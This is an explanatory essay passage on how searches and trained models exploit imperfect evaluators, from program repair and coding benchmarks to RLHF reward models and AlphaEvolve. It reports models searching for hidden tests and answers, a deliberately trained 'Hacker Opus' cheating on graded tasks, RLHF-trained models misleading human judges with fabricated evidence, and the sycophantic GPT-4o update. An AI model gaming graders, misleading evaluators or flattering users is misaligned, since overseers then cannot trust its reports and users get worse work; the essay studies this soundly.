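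Human programmers had been using the same weak test suites for years without deleting their security checks. Qi and colleagues say this is because developers understand the program more broadly and want it to be correct. A programmer who sees the cash machine refuse a £50 withdrawal knows why the check is there, and so wouldn't remove it. The test suite didn't have to catch the removal of a check until someone used it to direct a search.

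Researchers in automatic program repair now call a patch "plausible" if it passes the tests and "correct" only if it does what the developers intended. According to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), they responded to plausible but incorrect patches mainly by strengthening the tests, and some later began training models to predict which patches were correct.

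### Coding agents and the maintainers who review them

Language models write much better patches than GenProg did, and they can read the bug report, but their scores still often come from tests. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known benchmark for coding agents (language models that can edit files and run programs), contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the model gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix. A computer then applies the model's patch and, as with GenProg, runs one set of tests for the problem and another for things that already worked.

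METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared such tests with human review. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. It passed the original programmers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions and found none that the projects could have accepted without changes.

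Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. One of the four did the main task incorrectly, three had poor documentation, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix these four. The original programmers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks from scratch, so the agent's work was still useful. However, the sample is tiny, and the reviewers weren't the people who ran the projects.

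METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a review of 296 AI-written patches by four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. ("PR" is short for pull request, a proposed change to a project's code.) The maintainers weren't told where the patches came from. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. Some rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. In more serious cases, the patch broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

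METR measured how inconsistent the maintainers were by mixing in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. So competent judges often disagree about good work, and an agent that understood the project perfectly would still have some patches rejected.

METR cautions that the agents had one attempt each, while a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. But the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments appeared in all three projects.

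Bad structure is particularly hard for tests to detect because it often doesn't affect the current output. Suppose an agent copies the same tax calculation into nine places in a shop's software. The prices are all correct, so every test passes. But when the tax rate changes, someone has to update all nine copies, and if they miss one, some customers will be billed the wrong amount. SlopCodeBench, a more recent benchmark, tests for this kind of decay by having agents repeatedly extend their own earlier code.

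### Tests that reject good work

Tests can also be too strict. If a user files a bug report asking for a warning when a file is missing, and the test requires the exact words "File not found", a program that prints "No such file" will fail even though it gives the warning the user asked for.

In February 2026 OpenAI argued that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured progress at the frontier, because some tests were flawed and models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's report *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Baker (2026), in *Passing tests are not enough*, treats OpenAI's argument and METR's second study as parts of the same pattern.

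That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, even if the other 362 have no such flaws. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed in any way. METR's maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of them. These figures don't necessarily conflict, since OpenAI chose problems that models kept failing, and unfair tests are one reason a model might keep failing.

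This matters more when the tests train a model than when they only measure it. If a test rejects every correct solution, a model can earn the reward only by doing something other than solving the task correctly.

### Models trained on flawed graders

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether leading models would look for the answer to a hard programming problem instead of working it out. Gui set up an environment where the answer could not leak, but nearly every model tried to find it. The models searched the project's history for the real fix, and some went on to search the computer for hidden tests or a newer copy of the code. They did this mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks they learned the habit during training, in environments where the answer was available. This is plausible, but the searching doesn't by itself show where they learned it.

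GenProg could not reason about the tests it exploited, but a language model can. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it forms a picture of its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it infers the grader rewards. It reports that several frontier models have reasoned explicitly during training about what the grader rewards, without special prompting. Like the call-centre employee who hangs up, such a model can exploit a measure knowingly.

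If training rewards this, the habit might spread to everything else the model does. In August 2026, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, including malformed ones that encouraged cheating. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the resulting model, which the researchers called Hacker Opus, cheated on many other graded tasks. It also chose to hack when given a replica of the test in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face that July.

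On tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, and it refused to escape onto the internet when someone tried to persuade it. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

Earlier experiments had suggested that bad behavior learned in training spreads more widely. Astral Codex Ten describes one in which a model trained to write insecure code began giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a previous Anthropic study, in which models that learned to trick their reward systems could go on to deceive and sabotage. Nobody seems to know why Hacker Opus was different. Astral Codex Ten tentatively guesses that the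 model understood cheating as part of getting through its training, and so had no reason to act like a villain elsewhere.

The result is fairly reassuring for someone who asks such a model for advice. Its implications are less clear for a programmer who asks an agent to make all the tests pass, because that request is ordinary work but also closely resembles a graded task.

### Better tests, hidden tests and human review

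Many of these failures have ordinary fixes. Anyone who reads the libtiff scripts carefully can see that they never check the image, and running PHP's test scripts on an unpatched copy of PHP stops a broken patch from hiding its own failure. Making these fixes requires understanding testing, but not what people use PHP for.

Hiding the tests stops an agent from writing a program that just contains the expected answers. METR hid its tests in its first study, and its staff confirmed that no submission had cheated in that way. In several runs the agent had found the human programmer's solution online, and METR threw those runs out. But hidden tests can have the same gaps as visible ones. GenProg never read its tests. It only ran them and received the scores, which was enough to lead it to the deletions.

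More tests close more of the gaps, and computers can generate some of these tests. A program that crashes on random input almost certainly has a fault, whatever the program is for. Other faults are harder to recognise automatically. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) describes some researchers who check patches with a separate, automatically generated set of tests and others who read the patches. In a benchmark like GenProg's, a corrected version of each program already exists, so researchers can compare the patched program's output with that version's output, but someone with a new bug has no corrected version to use.

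Human review can catch what remains, and it is practical if people review only the winner. One GenProg run could score as many as 800 programs, but a person had to read only one patch of about five lines. The maintenance experiment showed that the reviewer must also ask the right question. Software could also detect some of the problems METR's reviewers complained about. For example, a program can check formatting and report which code no test covers.

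A program can't easily check whether a change suits the people who will use the software. GenProg stopped an attack on a directory server by removing the code that handled long tags, which left the server able to handle only 127 kinds of tag. Le Goues and colleagues judged this harmless because the server's requests use only about 30. To stop an attack on PHP, GenProg disabled PHP's ability to replace single characters in text. A website that used PHP to change commas into semicolons would have got its text back unchanged. The researchers considered this acceptable as an emergency measure, but warned that disabling a feature could do harm in other settings. Both patches had passed every test, so the scores didn't show which one had removed a feature that users might need.

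Even people who know the software well may disagree about what it should do. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that every program has a single true oracle, since one engineer or user may expect something different from another. For example, most people would call a balance of −£30 at a cash machine a bug, but at a bank that offers overdrafts it could be what the customer signed up for.

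## Language models judged by learned models of human preference

Nobody can write a test for whether an apology sounds sincere, but most people can say which of two apologies is better. Companies that train language models collect many such choices and use them to train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. The reward model can then score millions of answers that nobody has time to read. (GenJam's neural critic was an early, unsuccessful attempt at the same thing.) When these scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

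### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model reads a question and an answer, and gives the answer a single number, r. People supply only choices between two answers. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects the choices to the numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose a customer asks how to cancel a subscription. Answer A lists the steps, and the reward model gives it a score of 2.0. Answer B apologises at length and gets 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or 82%, that a person will prefer A.

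Then a person chooses an answer, and the training procedure penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that choice. If the person picks A, the penalty is −ln 0.82, or 0.20. If the person picks B, it is −ln 0.18, or 1.70. The procedure then slightly raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the other, with an adjustment about four and a half times as strong after the unexpected choice, B, as after A.

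Only the gap between scores matters, so 102 and 100.5 would give the same prediction as any other pair of scores 1.5 apart. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

The formula does not include people's reasons for preferring A. If the better answers in the data are also longer, the network can predict people's choices fairly well by giving longer answers higher scores.

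### The backflip and the robot hand

The best-known early demonstration involved robots rather than language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The robot began by moving at random. Every so often, a person watched two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A network learned to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning trained the robot to earn high scores from the network.

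This took about 900 choices and less than an hour of the person's time, while the robot got about 70 hours of simulated practice. The 900 pairs of two-second clips add up to one hour of footage, so the network had to judge nearly all of the practice by itself. That largely removes the bottleneck that made training GenJam so slow. According to DeepMind (2017), whose researchers took part, half an hour of feedback from a non-expert was enough in some cases.

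OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". Its researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring formula by hand, which combined the speed of backward rotation with height and a few other quantities. The robot trained on this formula did flip, but they thought it looked much less elegant. (They were judging their own method, and they had also made the 900 choices.)

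The human judges gave useful credit for partial success. In Enduro, a driving game, an agent that explores at random seldom passes another car, so the game's score gives it little to learn from. The judges tended to prefer clips in which the agent got closer to passing a car. The agent trained on their choices did better than one trained on the game's score.

The same method also produced a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so the judges mistakenly thought it was holding the object. They preferred these clips, and the training made the behaviour more common. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the judges see depth.

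The judges understood what grasping is, but they couldn't tell from two-dimensional video whether the hand was doing it. So an evaluator with human-level understanding can still fail if it lacks the information it needs. In this case, a simple sensor on the fingers might have detected a grasp more accurately than a person.

### Optimising too hard against a reward model

A reward model's errors matter more when a search selects for them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect using language models from the GPT-3 family. Those models are now very old, but later work still builds on the results.

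Gao and colleagues would have needed a huge number of human judgments to measure the effect with people, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in. This gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and whatever it preferred counted as right. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The smaller models served as proxies for the gold model.

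Next they ran best-of-n sampling with a proxy as the evaluator and scored each winner with the gold model. As they picked from more answers, the proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

They measured the strength of the selection by how far the chosen answers had moved from what the language model would ordinarily write. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. To calculate it, take each answer the new system gives, find the logarithm of how many times likelier that answer has become, and average the results. For best-of-n sampling, they calculate it from n alone:

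KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Picking the best of ten answers gives 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40. If d is the square root of the KL, the gain in the gold score is

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how fast the answers improve at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors eat into the improvement. Both depend on the reward model. For example, take the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gain in gold score |
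| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 1 million | 3.58 | 0.38 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α/2β = 2, which means choosing from about 147 answers. It returns to zero at d = α/β = 4, or about 24 million answers, where choosing does no better on average than taking the first answer.

Gao and colleagues guessed the formula from data with n up to 1,000. They then ran a new experiment with n up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the results well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the original data. For reinforcement learning they found a similar formula, R(d) = d(α − β ln d). Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL than best-of-n to get the same improvement, so the values of d for the two methods aren't comparable.

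Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the fall is that the search reaches answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even when they are already far too long. Independent random errors that follow a bell curve can't explain the fall, since stronger selection would then still improve the answers somewhat.

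These results fit the version of Yampolskiy's argument that applies only to strong optimisation. In the hypothetical example, using a fairly poor evaluator to choose from 147 answers gives a real improvement, and using it to choose from only ten gives 83% of that improvement.

### What larger reward models and more data change

Larger reward models went wrong more slowly. As Gao and colleagues increased the number of parameters, β fell smoothly, roughly linearly with the logarithm of that number. If β in the invented example fell from 0.25 to 0.125, the peak would move from 147 answers to 24 million, where the gain would be 2. With the worse reward model, a search over 24 million answers would gain nothing.

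More training data helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Making the language model larger had surprisingly little effect on over-optimisation. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, although the larger model gained less from the selection because it wrote better answers to begin with.

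The gold model is right by definition, so the experiment leaves out the mistakes of human judges, such as being fooled by the fake grasp. Gao and colleagues call this omission their main limitation. They also warn that the formulas may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate their evaluator, which the models they tested could not do.

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also described these methods. Correcting for the length of answers did not stop the decline in quality, and may have made it worse.

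Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, re-examined the effect of the amount of data with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold score each could reach. That score grew only with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons.

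Their theory explains why the growth might be so slow. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If knowing the quality of one answer reveals nothing about any other, the comparisons can at best help someone find the best of those 2M answers. The best of m draws from a bell curve is about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the average, which barely increases as m grows. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

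Reward models generalise from one answer to another, so the theory is too pessimistic about them in principle. But the experiment tested the proxies on new questions and still found slow growth. The growth stayed slow when the researchers added enough noise to flip about a third of the comparisons. With the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of a logarithm, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the result on human preferences.

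The KL divergence that a search can safely use grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data allows a fixed extra amount of optimisation. With few comparisons, it is better to stop the search early.

### People who accepted wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) studies the mistakes that a gold model leaves out. It examines whether training on human feedback makes a language model more correct or only more convincing.

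The researchers used two tasks whose right answers they knew. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired online, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with experience in the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests.

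For reading, the researchers trained the model with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences that users of a public chatbot site had expressed. For programming, they rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated the students, who in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

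After training, people approved of the models' output more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although it was hardly more correct. They also made more mistakes:

| Training reward | Judgments that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
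| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. The judges put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained model argued more consistently and cited evidence that it had selected misleadingly or made up. Before training, it might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to notice. After training, its programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, a program from the trained model passed every test that a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program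 for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the student's first test.

As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models on the correct verdicts instead of the imperfect rewards. These models got better at the tasks, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often.

This evidence has a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for their 2026 critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

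Their complaint concerns how the models came to produce such answers, but people were still misled by them. So the study remains decent evidence that capable people with only a few minutes to judge can approve of bad work. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary training on human feedback makes them do so more often, and the size of the increases is not reliable. Giving judges more time or other help might change the results, and Wen and colleagues call for more research on this.

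### The sycophantic update of April 2025

Something similar happened outside the laboratory when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

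ChatGPT's users can give a reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI had added these ratings to the other rewards it used in training, such as those for correct, helpful and safe answers. It believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's written rules for its models discourage sycophancy, but none of its pre-release checks tested for it. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the experts' unease and released the update.

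By Sunday 27 April OpenAI saw that this had been a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The users presumably meant their thumbs-up, but it records only their first reaction. Someone who asks whether to quit their job, and is told the plan is brave and inspiring, may like the reply that evening and regret following it a month later. So a human judgment can be a proxy too, even when the person is judging their own conversation and understands every word of it. The expert testers were also people, but they were asking how the model ought to behave.

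This is OpenAI's own account, written within days, and OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment. OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to let concerns like the testers' block a release even when the measurements look good.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier evidence of this effect was mostly observational, so it was often unclear whether the reward model, the training method or both were responsible. It traces how people's choices can bias the reward and how the biased reward can make the model more sycophantic. A small bias could grow in the process. Suppose, as an invented example, that people choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives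 flattery an extra reward of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

Aouad and colleagues use an idealised form of reinforcement learning in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(s × r), where r is the answer's reward and s is the strength of the training, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. With s = 10, an extra reward of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e², or about 7.4. A model that flattered half the time before training would flatter 88% of the time afterwards. Nobody in the example wanted that much flattery, and nearly half the choices went against it.

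### Retraining the evaluator as the model changes

If a model exploits a fixed evaluator, one remedy is to keep updating the evaluator. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that when they trained a network only on choices people made at the beginning of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. It kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same shots. They concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

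Gao and colleagues worked out how much this might help. Suppose a model covers the distance d in k equal steps, and the researchers train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances simply add up, each step gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)). The k steps together gain

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

which is βd ln k more than a single step would gain. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 4, again invented, one step gains about 2.6 and ten steps gain about 4.9. The formula can't hold for very large k, and retraining does nothing about the random errors that lower α.

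*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested the idea on a controlled benchmark in which the true preferences are known. Over-optimisation tended to decrease with each round as the reward models came closer to those preferences, but the improvements got smaller. Starting each round from the original language model was safe but limited what the training could achieve. With most other starting points, the model often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

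*Cooper* (2025) updated the reward model continuously while training a language model to solve mathematics problems. With a fixed reward model, accuracy on a standard set of problems collapsed from 58% to below 52% after about 120 training steps. Meanwhile the reward rose to nearly its maximum of 1, so anyone who looked only at the reward would have thought the training was going well. With the updated reward model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%, about where the other run had been before its collapse, so the updates mainly protected what the model had already learned. A simple rule for marking answers also avoided the collapse, but no such rule exists for tasks like writing an apology.

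Results are less encouraging where no such rule exists. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. Patterns that the reward model scored highly spread to most responses, and even to the models' private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. Retraining the reward model on these patterns did not prevent the hacking.

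The retrained reward model predicted people's choices correctly 78.61% of the time on a test set, compared with 78.48% for the original. No one would have detected the hacking from either figure.

Looking for suspicious patterns during training and adding a penalty for each one worked better. The models could then train for longer and gave better responses. This method has the same weakness as patching a wish after each bad outcome, because a penalty can only follow a pattern that has already appeared. It also hasn't been tried on models that train on many kinds of task at once.

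Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, try to find a reward model's flaws sooner. They train one model, the Hacker, to search for answers that a fixed reward model overrates, and a second, the Auditor, to recognise such answers from the activity inside the reward model. An Auditor trained on one kind of task also helped to suppress hacking on others. Hacking carried over between tasks too. A Hacker that had learned to exploit the reward model on programming tasks became more sycophantic, although its training did not reward sycophancy.

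Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that an evaluator and a model that keep adapting to each other may also come to share blind spots instead of removing them. This can happen even when people supply the new comparisons. If OpenAI had kept asking people to judge the robot hand from the same camera angle, each round would have further trained the reward model to score the fake grasp as a good one.

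## Algorithms evolved by AlphaEvolve and judged by a program

A reward model has learned some of what people want, and a search can exploit its mistakes. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, instead uses an ordinary program as its evaluator. The program runs each candidate and returns a score, without understanding anything. The system's understanding comes from the language model that makes the mutations, which was trained on a vast amount of code and mathematics. In Weasel, the mutations were random typing errors.

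### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve can change much larger programs than its forerunner, FunSearch, which dates from 2023 and evolved single functions. FunSearch beat the best known results on the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a certain kind of grid with no three in a line.

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) explain that a user describes the problem to AlphaEvolve in words and gives it a starting program (usually a naive one) and an evaluation function that it can't modify. A popular test problem is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The starting program might place 25 equal circles in five rows of five and squeeze a small one into a gap, which scores about 2.541. The evaluation function checks that no circles overlap or stick out of the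 square, then adds up the radii.

AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle, which Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) set out in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*:

1. The system picks one or more parent programs from its database, based on their scores.
2. It writes a prompt that contains the parent's code, the description of the problem and instructions for improving the program.
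3. A language model replies with a change to the code.
4. The evaluation function runs the changed program and scores it.
5. The system stores the program and its score in the database, where it can become a parent in turn.

The database holds separate populations, called islands, which occasionally exchange their best programs. The separation stops one early successful program from filling the database with its descendants. A run can last for days and produce tens of thousands of programs.

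### Results from 2025 and 2026

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The textbook method for two 4 × 4 matrices uses 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4 × 4 matrices. AlphaEvolve's method uses 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

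Saving one multiplication matters because a large matrix can be treated as a 4 × 4 matrix whose entries are smaller matrices. Two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices can be split this way five times, and (48/49)⁵ is about 0.90, so the new method needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. Checking the method means multiplying out its formulas and comparing the result with the textbook answer.

On the circle problem, AlphaEvolve raised the best known total from 2.6340 to 2.6358, or less than 0.1%. By May 2026, Ishibashi and colleagues had built a similar system, Vesper, which reached AlphaEvolve's level after about $38 of language model use and finished slightly higher, at 2.63599.

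In the study by Bäuerle and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, eleven mathematicians from outside the company used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems for three months. They found new solutions to several problems in their fields and published papers about them.

*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025) tested three open-source systems like AlphaEvolve on ten problems in computer systems research. One problem involved language models divided into parts called experts, each of which handles only some of the text. The experts run on many chips, and a load balancer has to copy the busy experts and spread the copies out so that no chip falls behind. The best evolved program worked out a new arrangement in 1.51 milliseconds, while an unpublished program from a leading AI company took 19.5 milliseconds to achieve a similar balance.

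### Understanding in the part that proposes changes

The evaluator for the load balancer only had to measure how evenly the work was spread and how long the program took. The language model supplied the ideas. One evolved program used Hamilton's method, an eighteenth-century rule for dividing seats in the US Congress among the states, to set the number of copies of each expert. Another, which ordered database transactions for efficiency, had each transaction "vote" on which should go first and counted the votes much as some elections do. Identifying these programs as good required no knowledge of elections.

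This is Turing's second reason for expecting an experimenter to be faster than evolution, except that here the experimenter is a language model. Becker and Gottschlich's blind search needed more than six million generations to print a four-word sentence, whereas Cheng and colleagues stopped every run after 100 iterations.

Ishibashi and colleagues compared Vesper with OpenEvolve, an unofficial open-source version of AlphaEvolve, on the circle problem. Both used the same language model and budget of 40 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). OpenEvolve prompted the model for one quick edit at a time, while Vesper let it read files, run its own code and correct its mistakes before submitting anything.

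| | Programs produced | Tokens per program | Best total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenEvolve | 1,510 | 26,500 | 2.54142 |
| Vesper | 452 | 89,600 | 2.63599 |

OpenEvolve's total matches, to all five decimal places, the total for five rows of five circles with a small circle in a gap, so it probably never got beyond that arrangement. Vesper did better with fewer than a third as many candidates, which suggests that more thought about each change can help more than extra rounds of selection. But this evidence comes from two runs on one problem, and the systems also differed in other ways.

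### How much the selection adds

If the model already knows so much, it might do nearly as well without evolution. One can test this with best-of-n sampling.

Researchers usually compare evolution with repeated sampling by giving both the same number of programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues argue in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (October 2026) that this is unfair. An evolutionary system's prompt includes the parent program and some of its predecessors, which the model has to read each time. In 600 runs with three evolutionary systems on five problems, each evolved program used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens on average, depending on the system and the problem. A program written from the problem description alone took 4,000 to 6,000. For the same money, sampling therefore gets about six attempts for every one that evolution gets.

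With equal tokens, evolution and sampling were within 5% of each other in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and problem. Evolution was ahead in all but one of these, where sampling was very slightly ahead. Evolution won clearly, by 23% to 28%, only on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think that repeatedly adjusting a good arrangement keeps improving it there, while on the other problems a fresh attempt is almost as good.

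The comparison somewhat favours sampling because it stops at 28 to 48 million tokens, when the evolutionary runs were still improving and sampling had nearly levelled off on most of the problems. The main experiment also used a small model, GPT-5 mini, and did not include AlphaEvolve. But the point about cost seems right and may also apply to the comparison in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, which gave evolutionary search and best-of-n the same number of ideas.

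On most of these problems, the evaluator's scores gave the evolutionary search surprisingly little direction. A model that never saw a score wrote programs nearly as good as those from 200 rounds of feedback, and the evaluator only had to pick the best one. This weakens the argument that the evaluator needs human-level understanding, which starts from the claim that the evaluator directs the search. Picking the best program can be simple, but the evaluator still has to do it correctly, since a mistake can make it pick a useless program out of thousands.

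### Yampolskiy's three conditions

Yampolskiy looked for nontrivial software that had evolved from scratch without human help. The evolved programs easily meet his standard for nontrivial, which is an hour's work for a programmer. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, the programs averaged between 262 and 458 lines, depending on the system, and some beat the best published algorithms.

Few of these algorithms were evolved from scratch. Many runs began with an existing algorithm, sometimes the best one in the literature. The search on the transaction problem came closer, because its starting program put the transactions in random order. It reached the best published algorithm, but Cheng and colleagues suspect that the algorithm was in GPT-5's training data. They then changed the problem to a version with no published solution that they knew of, and the search found a new algorithm that did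 better than the published one. Even so, the language model learned to program from code people wrote, so it is hard to call anything it produces "from scratch" in Yampolskiy's sense.

The condition about human help is clearly not met. People wrote the problem descriptions, chose the scores and built the simulators that tested the programs. Cheng and colleagues estimate this work at a few hours to a few days per problem. The researchers also gave the model hints. In one experiment with the load balancer, progress stopped after 12 iterations, and the model arrived at Hamilton's method only after the researchers suggested dividing the copies in proportion to demand.

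These searches cannot yet evolve a whole operating system. They work best when the changes are confined to one small part of a system, such as a scheduler, and when a reliable test takes little time. Cheng and colleagues say it is difficult to build an accurate simulator of an operating system that takes little compute to run. The simulator would also need to cover faults that users recognise only when they encounter them.

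### Getting a high score without solving the problem

The load balancer's evaluator was simple, and at first it was wrong. One program achieved an excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. Cheng and colleagues then added a rule that every expert must have at least one copy. A program can easily check this rule, but the researchers didn't think of it until they had seen a candidate break it.

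Oved and colleagues found a similar fault in the transaction problem. The highest-scoring program got five times the baseline score by scheduling only 3 of the 300 transactions. In the worst run, the 69 best distinct programs all used this trick, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score. One evolutionary system seemed to beat sampling by a factor of 5.06 on this problem, but the factor fell to 1.02 when the researchers counted only programs that scheduled every transaction.

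Rerunning a program doesn't always reveal the fault. In another problem, a candidate had to plan the cheapest way to send data between cloud computing centres. The simulator calculated the price from network information that the candidate had submitted, so false information could lower the calculated price. A second run reproduced the false price, and the researchers caught it only by comparing the submitted network with the real one.

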